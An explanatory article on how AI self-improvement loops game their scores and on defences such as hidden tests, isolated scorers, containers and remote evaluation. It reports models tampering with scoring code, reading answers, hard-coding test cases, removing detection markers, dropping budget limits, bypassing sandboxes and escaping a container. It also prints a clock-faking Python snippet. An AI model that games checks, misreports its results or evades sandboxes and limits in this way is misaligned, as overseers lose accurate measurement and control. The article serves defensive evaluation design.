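# Hidden tests and isolated scoring code as defences against gaming in self-improvement loops

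## What is a self-improvement loop, and how can its score be gamed?

A self-improvement loop is a cycle in which an AI model proposes a change to a program, a prompt or its own code, an automatic test scores the changed version, and a fixed rule keeps or drops it. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which search for new mathematics in this way, made the method well known. No person has to look at each change, so the cycle is fast and cheap. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used such loops on ten problems from computer systems research. Each run had 100 rounds, took eight hours or less and cost at most 30 dollars.

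A self-improvement loop keeps whichever version scores best, but a version can score better without doing the job better. *Gaming* means raising the measured score without a matching gain in what the score is meant to measure. Many papers call this reward hacking.

### The parts of the loop

In this fictional example, an engineer wants a faster routine for sorting numbers in ascending order. The engineer prepares ten lists of 1,000 whole numbers and stores the correct answer for each. The score is the share of lists sorted correctly, multiplied by the speed-up over the starting routine. The starting routine takes 200 milliseconds and sorts all ten lists correctly, so it scores 1 × 200/200 = 1.0.

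One round then goes as follows.

1. The *proposer*, a language model, receives the task description, the code of the *incumbent* (the best routine accepted so far) and its score of 1.0. It writes a different sorting method.
2. The new routine is the *candidate*. The proposer may write only in the file that holds the routine, which is the *editable region*. The test lists and the timing code sit elsewhere.
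3. The *evaluator* runs the candidate on the ten lists. All ten come out right in 50 milliseconds, which gives 1 × 200/50 = 4.0.
4. The *selection rule* compares 4.0 with 1.0 and makes the candidate the new incumbent.

In the next round the proposer tries a shortcut that takes 40 milliseconds but loses repeated numbers, so three lists come out wrong. Its score is 0.7 × 200/40 = 3.5, and the rule correctly drops it.

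Most real systems keep an archive of many past candidates instead of a single incumbent. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate search algorithm that picks which past candidates the proposer sees. In the sorting example, the same number is both the *visible score*, which the proposer sees and tries to raise, and the *selection score*, which determines which candidates are kept. A designer can instead use a different number for each.

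### What the loop may change

In the sorting example, the loop changes a solution, meaning a program that solves one problem. It does not change the proposer, so the term "self-improvement" applies only loosely.

A loop can also change the scaffold around a model, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a language model into a working system. The engineer might evolve the model's instructions for writing a sorting routine instead of the routine itself. Among the systems that Farahbakhsh and colleagues survey, GEPA rewrites prompts, while Meta-Harness uses a coding agent to review earlier scaffolds and their scores and decide what to change next.

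Finally, an agent can edit its own code. SICA, a coding agent in the same survey, repeatedly edits the scaffold it runs on, so the agent tested in one round proposes the edits in a later one.

What a loop is set up to improve affects how much of the system it can edit. A sorting routine doesn't need access to test files, so edits can be limited to a single function. An agent that improves its own code may well be editing the part that launches tests and collects their results.

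### Five routes to a false score

The best honest routine so far scores 4.0. Each of the following beats it.

A candidate that runs in the same process as the evaluator can change the scoring code. For example, a few lines can replace the clock so that every run appears to take one millisecond, which gives a score of 200. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found this weakness in a signal-processing benchmark. A candidate that replaced the scorer's correlation function with a function returning a billion received a score of 200 million. Another printed a score of a billion and exited, and the evaluator passed that score on.

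**A candidate can read the answers.** The correct lists are stored in a file. The candidate opens it and returns the right one in two milliseconds, for a score of 100. The scoring code is intact and works as written. This kind of gaming occurred in a load-balancing task in *AgentDiscover*, where a program must spread parts of an AI model over several processors before it knows the coming workload. Candidates that read the file with the future workload raised their balance score from 0.25 to 0.44. A word blocklist did not stop them, because a program can assemble a file path indirectly.

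**Exploiting something the evaluator fails to check.** Suppose the engineer removes the answer file and checks only that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. An empty list passes, and it takes a tenth of a millisecond to return, so it scores 2,000. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such stories, describes a real case in which GenProg, a system that repairs programs by artificial evolution, "fixed" a faulty sorting routine by making it always return an empty list. Newer benchmarks have similar gaps. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) reports that a program for scheduling database transactions scored about four times any earlier result by scheduling only one transaction out of 100 in each workload. It skipped the other 99, which the evaluator never counted.

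**Fitting the particular test cases.** All ten lists happen to contain only numbers between 0 and 999. A candidate can count how often each value occurs and write the values out in order, which takes 10 milliseconds and scores 20, but it crashes on the first negative number. A cruder candidate uses *fingerprinting*, which means it identifies the list from its first few numbers and prints a memorised answer. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, found language models doing something similar when they optimised programs for graphics processors. In one task, every tested configuration had a parameter d equal to 2. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for d = 2, and the program became 8.14 times faster on those configurations. With d = 3, it was slower than the program the search had started from.

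**Learning about hidden tests through repeated scores.** The engineer now adds ten *hidden tests*, lists that neither the proposer nor the candidate can read, and reports the hidden score after each round. The proposer removes the code that handles negative numbers. The hidden score stays at ten out of ten, so no hidden list contains a negative number. Next it removes the code for numbers above 999, and so on. After thirty rounds the routine may fit the hidden lists as tightly as the visible ones, although nobody has opened the file. Information about hidden tests that reaches the proposer is called *leakage*. Gallego proves that a single bit per round, "kept" or "dropped", can be enough to inflate a score, provided that programs can behave differently on different test cases. Other feedback can leak far more. In the load-balancing task the loop returned whatever a candidate printed, so candidates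 printed their hidden inputs and later ones hard-coded the answers. This raised the best score from 0.153, achieved honestly, to 0.201.

Each route has a defence aimed at it.

| Route | Score in the sorting example (honest best: 4) | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the scoring code | 200 | Compute the score in a process that the candidate cannot enter or edit |
| Reading the answers | 100 | Keep answers and future data where the candidate cannot open them |
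| Exploiting an unchecked requirement | 2,000 | Check the whole requirement, where possible by exact computation |
| Fitting the test cases | 20 | Score on hidden tests |
| Learning through repeated scores | creeps upward | Limit what the proposer learns from hidden scores; re-score the winner on *fresh tasks*, which played no part in the search |

A defence against one route can be useless against another. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) ran scripted attacks on machine-learning tasks, with 120 episodes per setting for each of two models. When a clean outside copy of the evaluator computed the score, every attempt to tamper with scoring failed, but every attempt to read the test data succeeded. Blocking access to the test data had the opposite result. No attack succeeded when both measures were used together. The scripts tried only these two routes, so the result does not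 cover unchecked requirements or overfitted programs.

### Why no intent is needed

GenProg did not use a language model. It altered code and made more variants of the versions that passed more tests, and this was enough to produce the empty-list solution.

If one proposal in a hundred returns an empty list by accident, the chance of at least one such accident in 100 rounds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The first one scores 2,000 and becomes the incumbent, and no legitimate routine will ever displace it. A longer search makes such an accident more likely. *Evolution or Illusion?* found the scheduling programs because it repeated each search forty times; one or three repeats would rarely have found them.

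In the clearest recent case, the loss of a few characters of code inflated the score. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, evolved programs that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to discard on long prompts. Two of four runs reported a score of 95.6, level with a model that discards nothing. An edit had removed the short expression that cut the list of entries down to the most important ones, so the programs kept everything and lost no accuracy. With the expression restored, they scored 68.2 and 27.0. In a longer run, the same error appeared in a function that the researchers had marked as off limits. The search software did not enforce the marks, and its standard prompt did not include them. The model was running with its reasoning switched off, and it is hard to see a plan to cheat here. Still,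 the broken program won, and the search discarded an earlier one that had scored about 90.7 without the error.

When a loop keeps a population of programs, exploits that produce false scores also spread from one program to another. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) describes a run in which the 69 best distinct programs all used the same exploit. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) calls the pattern inherited gaming. After a model had found a shortcut, it did not return to legitimate methods, and this was more common with stronger models.

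A model may still sometimes know that it is gaming the score. When Claude Opus 4.7 added its fast path for d = 2, it described this in its explanation as "the benchmark case". In another of Gallego's tasks, the same model made a change that ran at about a third of the original speed on the untested setting, and it never mentioned that setting in ten rounds of written reasoning. The damage to the measurement is the same whether or not the model knows. In a 2025 note on cheating in AI evaluations, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, and treats the model's intent as a separate question.

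### Gaming, overfitting and plain failure

A score can also be too high for reasons other than gaming. Suppose the honest routine that scores 4.0 crashes when it receives an empty list, and none of the ten test lists is empty. This is plain failure, because fixing the bug would leave the score at 4.0. The routine that counts values between 0 and 999 is overfitting, because it sorts lists of that kind faster but the gain does not carry over to others. The routine that returns an empty list is gaming in the plain sense, because it sorts nothing and its whole score comes from a flaw in the evaluator.

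Fingerprinting is a borderline case of reward hacking, and researchers classify it differently. Cheng and colleagues classify hard-coded behaviour as overfitting and reserve "reward hacking" for exploiting loopholes, as when a load balancer gave zero weight to 97% of the components it was supposed to balance. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) count a program as hacking if it copies values from the visible tests.

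One way to tell gaming from honest failure is to undo the suspected trick and score again. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) shows this with three scripted episodes of an office task, in which an agent must match six orders to delivery records and its visible score is the share of orders marked complete. In the first episode, the agent works through all six orders but makes mistakes in three. In the second, it matches three correctly and marks all six complete. In the third, it matches three and deletes the rest from the list. All three episodes have a visible score of 1.0 and a true score of 0.5. Undoing the false marks or the deletions lowers the visible score to 0.5, but the honest failure has no trick to undo, so its visible score stays at 1.0. Kezendirane notes that labelling an episode as gaming in this way still doesn't show whether the agent took a deliberate shortcut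 or was confused.

Most experiments have no such repair step and rely on the gap between visible and hidden results. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) subtract the hidden pass rate from the visible one and count the difference as reward hacking. They argue that the written specification covers everything the hidden tests check, so an agent that followed it would pass both sets of tests. But an agent that tried to follow it and made mistakes would show the same gap, and Khalifa and colleagues state that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of hacking. The gap can also miss reward hacking, which *EvilGenie* (2025) found in programs that failed even the visible tests.

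Some mismatches between the reported and trusted scores involve no misconduct. Atinafu and Cohen included a control agent that changed nothing, and its two scores still differed in 7 of 120 episodes with one model and 4 of 120 with the other. They label such cases inconclusive.

Gallego went through the code instead. Of 53 programs that had become faster on the tested configurations, 16 failed to carry the gain over to a hidden one. Nine of these had tuned themselves to the tested configurations, two gave wrong answers on a branch that no test ran, and three were overfitted. The other two had no fault, but the hidden configuration was already running close to the hardware's limit, which left little speed to gain. The scores alone would not have separated the harmless programs from the gamed ones. One harmless program was 1.40 times faster on the tested configurations and 1.01 times faster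 on the hidden one, while one gamed program was 1.33 and 1.01 times faster.

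## How is scoring code kept out of a candidate's reach?

In the sorting example, a candidate can replace the clock and score 200 without sorting any faster. An engineer has several ways to prevent this, from an instruction in the prompt to a scoring service on another machine. The weaker ones restrict only what the proposer edits, and the stronger ones also restrict what the candidate can do while it runs.

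| Protection | What it stops | What the candidate can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to touch the scorer | Nothing by force | Read and change everything |
| Marked editable block | Edits outside the block, if the software enforces the marks | Run any code from inside the block |
| Read-only files | Edits to the scorer on disk | Read the scorer and any answers beside it; change the scorer in memory |
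| Hash check | Nothing in advance, but it reveals edited files | Change the scorer in memory; edit files that the check leaves out |
| Clean outside copy of the scorer | Any benefit from editing the scorer in the workspace | Read the test data; tamper with files that the clean copy loads |
| Separate process or container | Changes to the scorer's memory | Read whatever is within its reach; choose what it sends back |
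| Remote service that receives only outputs | Reading the scorer or the answers | Choose its outputs; learn from the scores that come back |

### Instructions and small edits

Telling an agent not to cheat is easy and has some effect. In the PostTrainBench benchmark, an agent trains a small language model to do well on a given test, and the prompt tells the agent not to modify the scoring file or train on the test questions. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, ran it with and without the four rules that forbid specific cheats. With the rules, none of four runs cheated, and the best score on a programming test was 68%. Without them, four of five runs cheated, several by training on the test questions, and these scored between 70% and 99%. The comparison is rough because the runs differed in length and in the model being trained. In the same paper's much larger main experiment,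 an explicit rule against shortcuts made little difference.

OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, goes further by letting the engineer mark the part of a program that should evolve. The proposer can then submit a *diff*, a list of lines to replace, instead of a whole new file, and the software can reject any replacement outside the marked block. This check is necessary. In Poudel and colleagues' cache experiments, the marks failed because nothing enforced them.

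Cheng and colleagues recommend diffs because full-file rewrites led to more frequent and subtler gaming in their runs. One of their tasks, Prism, assigns AI models to graphics processors with limited memory. A full rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit. Checking the limit then caused an error, which the new program caught and ignored, so the limit no longer applied. With diffs, the memory limit could have sat outside the editable block. In another task, Cloudcast, the loop was supposed to improve only the function that finds cheap routes for copying data between clouds. A full rewrite left some of the data unsent, which cut the apparent cost by 90%.

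Small edits limit variety because they keep each program close to its parent. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with diffs and moving to full rewrites only when the search needs more diverse programs. Before that switch, the engineer should remove any code that does not need to evolve. They also suggest capping the number of changed lines. These measures don't help against a small fault inside the block, such as the few missing characters that inflated the cache scores.

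### Why a locked file is not enough

An engineer can make the scoring file read-only, so that the operating system blocks changes to it, and can also compare hashes of the file taken before and after each round. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any edit to the file changes the hash. The *EvilGenie* benchmark checks for edited test files to detect gaming, and also uses hidden tests and model judges.

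Both measures protect the file on disk. The scorer, however, runs from a copy in memory. If it loads the candidate into the same process, the two share that memory, and in a language such as Python any code can replace a function that other code is about to call. A candidate for the sorting task could contain a working sort routine and these three lines:

```python
import time
ticks = iter([0.0, 0.001] * 1000)
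time.perf_counter = lambda: next(ticks)
```

The scorer times each sort by calling `time.perf_counter()` before and after it. The first call now returns 0 and the second returns 0.001, so every sort appears to take one millisecond. The scoring file hasn't changed, so its hash still matches.

Language models can find ways to tamper with scoring code without help. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a programming-contest task in which OpenAI's o3 replaced the function that judged its solutions with one that always reported success. The first replacement failed because the scorer couldn't call an object of that type. The model worked out why, rewrote it, and submitted a trivial program that scored 100% on every problem.

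Changing the order of events does not solve this. If the scorer defines its tests before the candidate runs, the candidate can overwrite them. If the scorer computes the correct answers first, they may still be in memory when the candidate starts. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out this weakness in KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks for programs that run on graphics processors. KernelBench runs the trusted program before the generated one, so the generated program can pick up the trusted program's results.

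### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known case of a loop gaming its own scorer used KernelBench. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a loop that translates operations from PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, into *kernels*, small programs for Nvidia's graphics processors, and then evolves them to run faster. The evaluator compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and timed the kernel. Sakana AI advertised speed-ups of 10 to 100 times on common operations, but its technical report gave a median of 1.52 times over the 186 tasks in which the kernel at least matched PyTorch.

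Within days, a Twitter user who tested the kernels found that the system had cheated. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), the company's own report, acknowledges in its limitations section that the search had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check "in a small percentage of cases". In a less reassuring public statement, quoted by Halfacree (2025) in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said this happened "in a number of cases" and that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana AI apologised and promised to revise the results.

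Halfacree also mentions kernels that reused results from an earlier PyTorch run. This probably worked because releasing memory usually leaves the old contents in place. A kernel that allocates a block of the same size may receive the one that holds PyTorch's correct answer, and it can return that answer without computing anything. The kernel then appears both correct and extremely fast. Read-only files and hash checks would not have detected this, because no scoring file changes.

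Sakana AI then built a stricter test system, which Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. It runs each kernel from several starting states and on several input settings, and times it in more than one way. The same paper re-examines 200 KernelBench tasks with a new version of the loop. The average speed-up was 3.13 times on all 200 and 1.49 times after the researchers removed flawed tasks.

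Isolating the scoring code would not have fixed most of these flaws. In some tasks the PyTorch program did needless work, and in others the output hardly depended on the input. One KernelBench function, for example, takes the mean of a softmax. A softmax turns n numbers into n positive shares that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. A kernel can ignore its input, return that constant and pass the correctness check without tampering with it.

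### Moving the scorer out of the workspace

A stronger arrangement computes the score after the candidate has finished, using a clean copy of the scorer stored outside the candidate's workspace. Edits to the workspace copy then have no effect. The clean copy still has to load something the candidate produced, such as a file of predictions or a trained model. If it loads the candidate's code into its own process, the memory problem returns. Opening a trained model can also run code if the model is saved in certain file formats.

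Running the candidate in a separate process closes this gap. In the sorting example, the evaluator would start the candidate as its own program, start a clock, send it a list, read the reply, stop the clock and check the order. The operating system keeps the two programs' memory separate, so a candidate that replaces its own clock doesn't affect the evaluator's. The evaluator must treat the reply as data to check, because otherwise a candidate can print a high score, as one did in Farahbakhsh and colleagues' signal-processing benchmark.

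Two processes under the same user account can usually open the same files, including the answer file. A container, which gives a program its own restricted view of files and network connections, can remove this access, but only if the engineer considers what goes into it. NIST describes agents that searched a project's version history and found information about its future state while working on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Other models looked up benchmark answers online. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered their performance by about 15%.

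Containers can also fail outright if the software around them has a flaw. During an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, two models found a previously unknown flaw in software that connected their isolated environment to the outside. They used it to reach the internet, broke into Hugging Face's servers and accessed the test's solutions there. The task was about exploiting software flaws, and OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for it, so such an escape is much less likely in a loop that tunes sorting routines.

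The strictest arrangement puts the scoring code on a remote service that receives only the candidate's outputs. A candidate that predicts loan defaults would send its predictions and get back a score, and the true labels would never be on its machine. It could still infer some labels by varying its predictions and comparing the scores. Outputs alone also aren't enough to score every task. A service that receives sorted lists can check their order, but to measure sorting speed it would have to run the candidate itself, on hardware the candidate doesn't control.

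### What happened when researchers locked the evaluator

Few experiments compare these protections directly. The most systematic is *RewardHackingAgents*, in which Atinafu and Cohen gave agents three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk from tables, classifying small images, and judging whether film-review sentences are positive or negative. Each workspace held the data, a training script, an evaluation script, and a reference version of the metric. The agent could propose changes to any of these files.

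The researchers varied two protections. When they locked the evaluator, a clean outside copy of it computed the score. When they blocked the data, any attempt to read test data during training caused an error. The four settings had neither protection, one of the two, or both. Besides the scripted attackers described earlier, the researchers ran unscripted agents, given only the goal of improving the metric, for 240 episodes per setting and model.

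| Setting | Scripted tampering succeeded | Scripted data leakage succeeded | Unscripted runs with a corrupted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for tampering are less informative than they look because, when the evaluator is locked, the system replaces the reported score with the trusted one. An edited evaluation script therefore cannot affect the result.

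The 50% tampering rate for unscripted agents may be a poor estimate of how often agents in general tamper. It pools two agent designs, called "naive" and "instruction", with 120 episodes each, so it would be exactly half if one design always tampered and the other never did. If every episode had an even chance of tampering, exactly 120 of 240 would involve tampering only about one time in twenty. Yet the reported rate is 0.5 for both models, although rounding could hide small differences. A consistent difference between the designs seems the more natural explanation, but Atinafu and Cohen give no breakdown by design that would confirm it.

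The models, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion, were also very weak by current standards. Their edits raised the reported scores well above the true ones. But any change to the evaluation script counted as an attempt, and models this small may change it without understanding what it does.

The logs show no attempts by the unscripted agents to read test data during training. But the logging ran in the same process as the agent's code, and Atinafu and Cohen note that it can miss reads by other programs the code starts. The block on test data depends on the same mechanism, so a candidate might get past it by launching a second program to read the file. The study does not cover escapes from the operating system's controls or tampering with the training data.

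Locking the evaluator added 25 to 31% to the median running time of the unscripted agents. Both protections together added about 2% for a control agent that changed nothing. The researchers attribute the difference to the unscripted agents' longer runs, which included more evaluations and trusted checks. The slowdown is modest for a loop that runs overnight.

### When the answers stay readable

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad and colleagues tested much stronger models in a setup that many engineers would consider reasonable. The evaluator was read-only. It needed the correct answers for the public test, so these were in a data file that the agent could also open, but the instructions forbade any other use of them. Each agent repeatedly edited a solution file, ran the evaluator and tried to improve the public score. The researchers then also scored the final solution on a hidden test.

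All three tasks contained a planted shortcut that worked on the public test and failed on the hidden one:

- In the first, each row of data belonged to an entity, such as a customer, with its own fixed offset that the other columns could not predict. Every entity had four rows in the training data and one in the public test, so an agent could average the four known values. The hidden test had new entities.
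- In the second, every public test row had four near-copies in the training data with exactly the same answer, ready for copying. The hidden rows had none.
- In the third, the answers were coin flips. An honest model could expect 50% accuracy, and anything reliably better had to come from the public answers or from repeated scoring against them.

Seven agents each attempted 180 runs, half of them with an added rule to reject improvements that came from leakage, duplicates or overlapping entities. Two model judges then decided whether each submitted solution had gamed the score. The table shows the share of runs labelled as gaming, averaged over the two judges.

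| Agent | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The overall rate was 57.1%. Kimi's figure is low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among its runs that did, the rate was 46.8%.

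Most of the gaming counted in the 57.1% rate didn't require opening any forbidden file. The rate was 82.5% on the overlapping entities and 72.5% on the near-copies, and in both cases the training data held everything the agent needed. Without the added rule, it's debatable whether averaging a customer's past values is gaming, since the agent was told to get the lowest error but not that new customers would follow. The 54.0% rate under the explicit rule is therefore stronger evidence.

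The rule often changed what agents wrote more than what they submitted. In matched pairs of runs where agents gamed the score both with and without the rule, they openly questioned their own method in 9.7% of runs without it and 26.5% of runs with it, but submitted the solution anyway.

The coin-flip task gives the closest evidence of what agents do when they can read the answers. Prasad and colleagues found that agents frequently read the forbidden labels and used them to compare models or search for good combinations. Under the judges' instructions, this was not gaming if the final solution showed no trace of it and scored near chance on the hidden test, so the task's 16.3% gaming rate understates how often agents broke the rule. Moving the labels to a machine the agents could not reach would have stopped them from reading the file, but would have changed very little on the other two tasks.

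## What must stay fixed when an agent rewrites itself?

Suppose the engineer now evolves a coding agent instead of a sorting routine. The agent receives 50 bugs from real software projects and may spend up to two dollars on model calls for each. Its score is the share of bugs it fixes. The editable region is the agent's own program, which also writes the log, runs the tests, wraps the tools, tracks spending and controls when the agent stops.

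An agent can raise its score by changing any of these parts, without fixing another bug. It can make the test runner count crashed tests as passes, or give itself extra attempts by making the budget counter skip failed model calls. Changing the stopping rule can also raise the score if the evaluator divides by the number of bugs that the log lists as attempted. Suppose the agent fixes 20 of the 50 bugs, or 40%. If it abandons the 25 hardest bugs before logging them, its score rises to 20/25, or 80%. None of these edits changes the scoring code, and some look like sensible engineering, since giving up early on hopeless bugs does save money.

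### Proof before the rewrite

The strictest solution is the theoretical machine described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003). It can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Its program contains a problem solver, which acts in the world, and a proof searcher, which runs alongside it. The machine also holds axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about its environment, and its *utility function*, a formula for what it should maximise, such as expected future reward.

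The proof searcher looks for pairs, each made up of a possible rewrite and a proof. The machine carries out the rewrite only if the proof establishes that

u(switch now) > u(keep the current program),

where u is the utility function currently in force. Keeping the current program includes continuing the search, so the right-hand side already counts any better rewrite that the machine might find later. A proof therefore shows that switching now beats waiting, which is why Schmidhuber calls such rewrites globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent.

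The machine may replace even its proof searcher, its axioms and its utility function. But a new utility function must be provably better according to the old one, so the machine cannot adopt a formula that simply gives it huge rewards. The initial program can extend a proof only through a small set of instructions that cannot add a false theorem, and no rewrite can change values that the hardware controls, such as the clock.

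The proof protects the formula, which may not capture what the designer wanted. Schmidhuber notes that if endlessly repeating one "pleasure center-activating action" brings the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. The machine must also forgo any improvement it cannot prove. That would rule out most changes to a coding agent, since nobody knows how to prove that a new search tool will help a language model fix bugs.

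### Measurement after the rewrite

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced the proof with a test. A coding agent edits its own code, and the loop runs each new version on a coding benchmark. Any version that can still edit code joins an archive from which the loop picks later parents. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified, up from 20%.

The Gödel machine judges a rewrite while the old program is still running. A loop that judges rewrites by measurement has to run the new version first, so the rewritten code helps produce the evidence used to judge it.

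This caused trouble in a side experiment on invented tool use. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out tool calls and their results, including reports of passing tests, as plain text without running anything. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to its record of each real tool call. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model had imitated a call. Each version of the agent attempted three tasks and could earn two points on each, one for a log without invented calls and one for using tools every time it called the model.

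The researchers hid the functions that searched for the markers, but the code that wrote the markers was part of the agent. Over 150 rounds, one version reached an average of 1.67 without gaming the score. Its ancestors had tried several remedies, such as deleting invented calls from the output. Another version reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits. It had replaced the markers with a differently formatted record, despite instructions not to change them. The detector then found no markers, so it reported no invented calls. A comment in the code describes the change as a switch to a "structured format".

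Zhang and colleagues report that gaming was more frequent when the agent could read the detection functions. They give no counts, so it's unclear how much hiding the functions helped. Locking the detector doesn't make it secure if the agent can still edit the code that supplies its input.

The engineer could fix this by moving the record out of the agent. The agent would send each tool request to a fixed program, which would run the tool and write the log, and the detector would compare the model's text with that log. An easier measure is to fail any run whose markers are missing. This would have caught the agent that scored perfectly, but not a version that wrote the markers to the log and kept them out of the text the model reads and imitates.

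### Where existing systems draw the line

| System | What the agent may rewrite | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All its software, after a proof | Hardware-controlled values such as the clock |
| STOP | The program that improves other programs | Language model, scoring function, tasks |
| SICA | Its whole codebase, including its overseer and two of its benchmarks | Language models, questions from two public benchmarks |
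| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its tools, workflow and logging | Language model, benchmark, archive, choice of parents, prompt that proposes changes |
| Hyperagents | All of the agent's code, including the procedure that proposes changes | Language model, evaluator, task data, number of rounds, choice of parents |

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) shows that a self-improvement loop can remove limits written inside the code it edits. STOP evolved an *improver*, a short program that asks a language model for better versions of some code and returns the one that scores best. In each round, the improver receives its own code to improve. At first, its prompt stated the budget for model calls and scoring calls, but later versions dropped these limits for "simplification". When nothing enforced the limits, programs that ignored them performed better, so the loop favoured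 those programs.

The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the scoring function, which the improver receives from outside. They also had the improver call the model through an object that enforces the limits. At least one proposed improver tried to create a new model object with higher limits. An engineer can prevent this by keeping the password for the model service outside the agent's container, so that every call must pass through a fixed counter.

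Safety settings were not secure either. The original improver ran generated code in a sandbox, a restricted environment that was switched on by an argument in the improver's own code. Zelikman and colleagues generated 10,000 drafts with GPT-4 and searched them for text that would run code outside the sandbox. They found it in 0.42% of drafts, and in 0.46% when the code carried a warning not to change the setting, which was not a statistically significant difference. At the lower rate, a search with 100 independent drafts has about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one that bypasses the sandbox. The stated reason for the bypass was typically efficiency.

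STOP's scoring function stayed fixed but still returned an "accuracy" of over 1000% on one task. It divided the number of matches between predicted and correct answers by the number of answers, but the predictions were in an array of an unexpected shape. In the Python library the function used, comparing a row of 20 answers with a column of 20 predictions gives 400 comparisons. If half of them match, the calculated accuracy is 200/20, or 1000%. A fixed evaluator therefore also has to check the form of its input.

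The Self-Improving Coding Agent, SICA, has a much larger editable region. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, let it edit its whole codebase, which also defines two of its four benchmarks. The loop ranks versions by

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s),

with cost and time capped at those limits and U halved after a timeout. Half the weight therefore depends on meters. The starting agent averaged $1.91 and 130 seconds per problem. If a faulty meter reported zero for both, U would rise by about 0.16, as much as from a gain of 31 percentage points on the benchmarks.

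The published figures show no sign of this. Over 15 rounds, the average cost fell only to $1.70 and the average time only to 115 seconds. Scores on the two internal benchmarks rose modestly, from 82% to 91% and from 35% to 40%, whereas an agent that had rewritten those tests could have given itself full marks. The design does not offer the same reassurance. SICA can also edit its overseer, a language model that checks on the agent every 30 seconds and can stop it. If the cost figure includes the overseer's calls, the formula rewards a version that runs the overseer less often.

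The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps more outside the agent, including the prompt that proposes each change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reprints that prompt. It shows the language model proposing the change both the agent's failed attempt and SWE-bench's official tests for the bug, which were hidden from the agent while it worked. The prompt does call for improvements that aren't specific to any one bug, and the best agent also improved on Polyglot, a separate benchmark in several programming languages, scoring 28.9% against the starting agent's 14.2%. Most of the gain on SWE-bench is therefore unlikely to come from memorised tests.

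Hyperagents extend the Darwin Gödel Machine by making the procedure that proposes changes editable too. The agent can also rewrite its logging, but this is less risky than in the marker experiment because the evaluator doesn't need the agent's log. The evaluator tests the agent's answers by comparing them with stored ones or using them to train a simulated robot.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, another successor, differs mainly in how it chooses parents. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the machine rates an agent by the combined performance of all its descendants, since a mediocre agent may have excellent ones. Under certain assumptions, knowing this measure's true value is provably enough to simulate the Gödel machine. A real loop can only estimate the value from benchmark scores, so one descendant with a falsely high score would also raise the estimates for all its ancestors.

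### Does a fixed evaluator cap improvement?

Some researchers object that anything fixed limits how far a system can improve. Schmidhuber argues that his machine is optimal only if all of its software can be modified, because a hardwired part can never shed its inefficiencies. *Hyperagents* reports that progress in its experiments levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and suggests that the fixed tasks and scoring may be partly responsible. A loop can also lose a skill that its evaluator doesn't measure, because losing it doesn't lower the score.

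A system can improve how it searches without changing how it is scored. In Hyperagents, agents predicted whether conferences had accepted research papers. The starting agent scored zero on held-out papers because its answers were in the wrong format. With the same evaluator in both cases, accuracy reached 71% when agents could rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, but stayed at zero in the median run when the original procedure made every change.

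The researchers also tried letting agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. Average performance across two kinds of task was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 when agents could rewrite the rule, and 0.532 with the rule the researchers designed by hand. The differences were not statistically significant, so there is no evidence yet that letting agents rewrite the rule beats a good fixed one. It also adds a risk, because the newest agent's code chose the parents in this trial, and such code could select its own agent every time, whatever its score.

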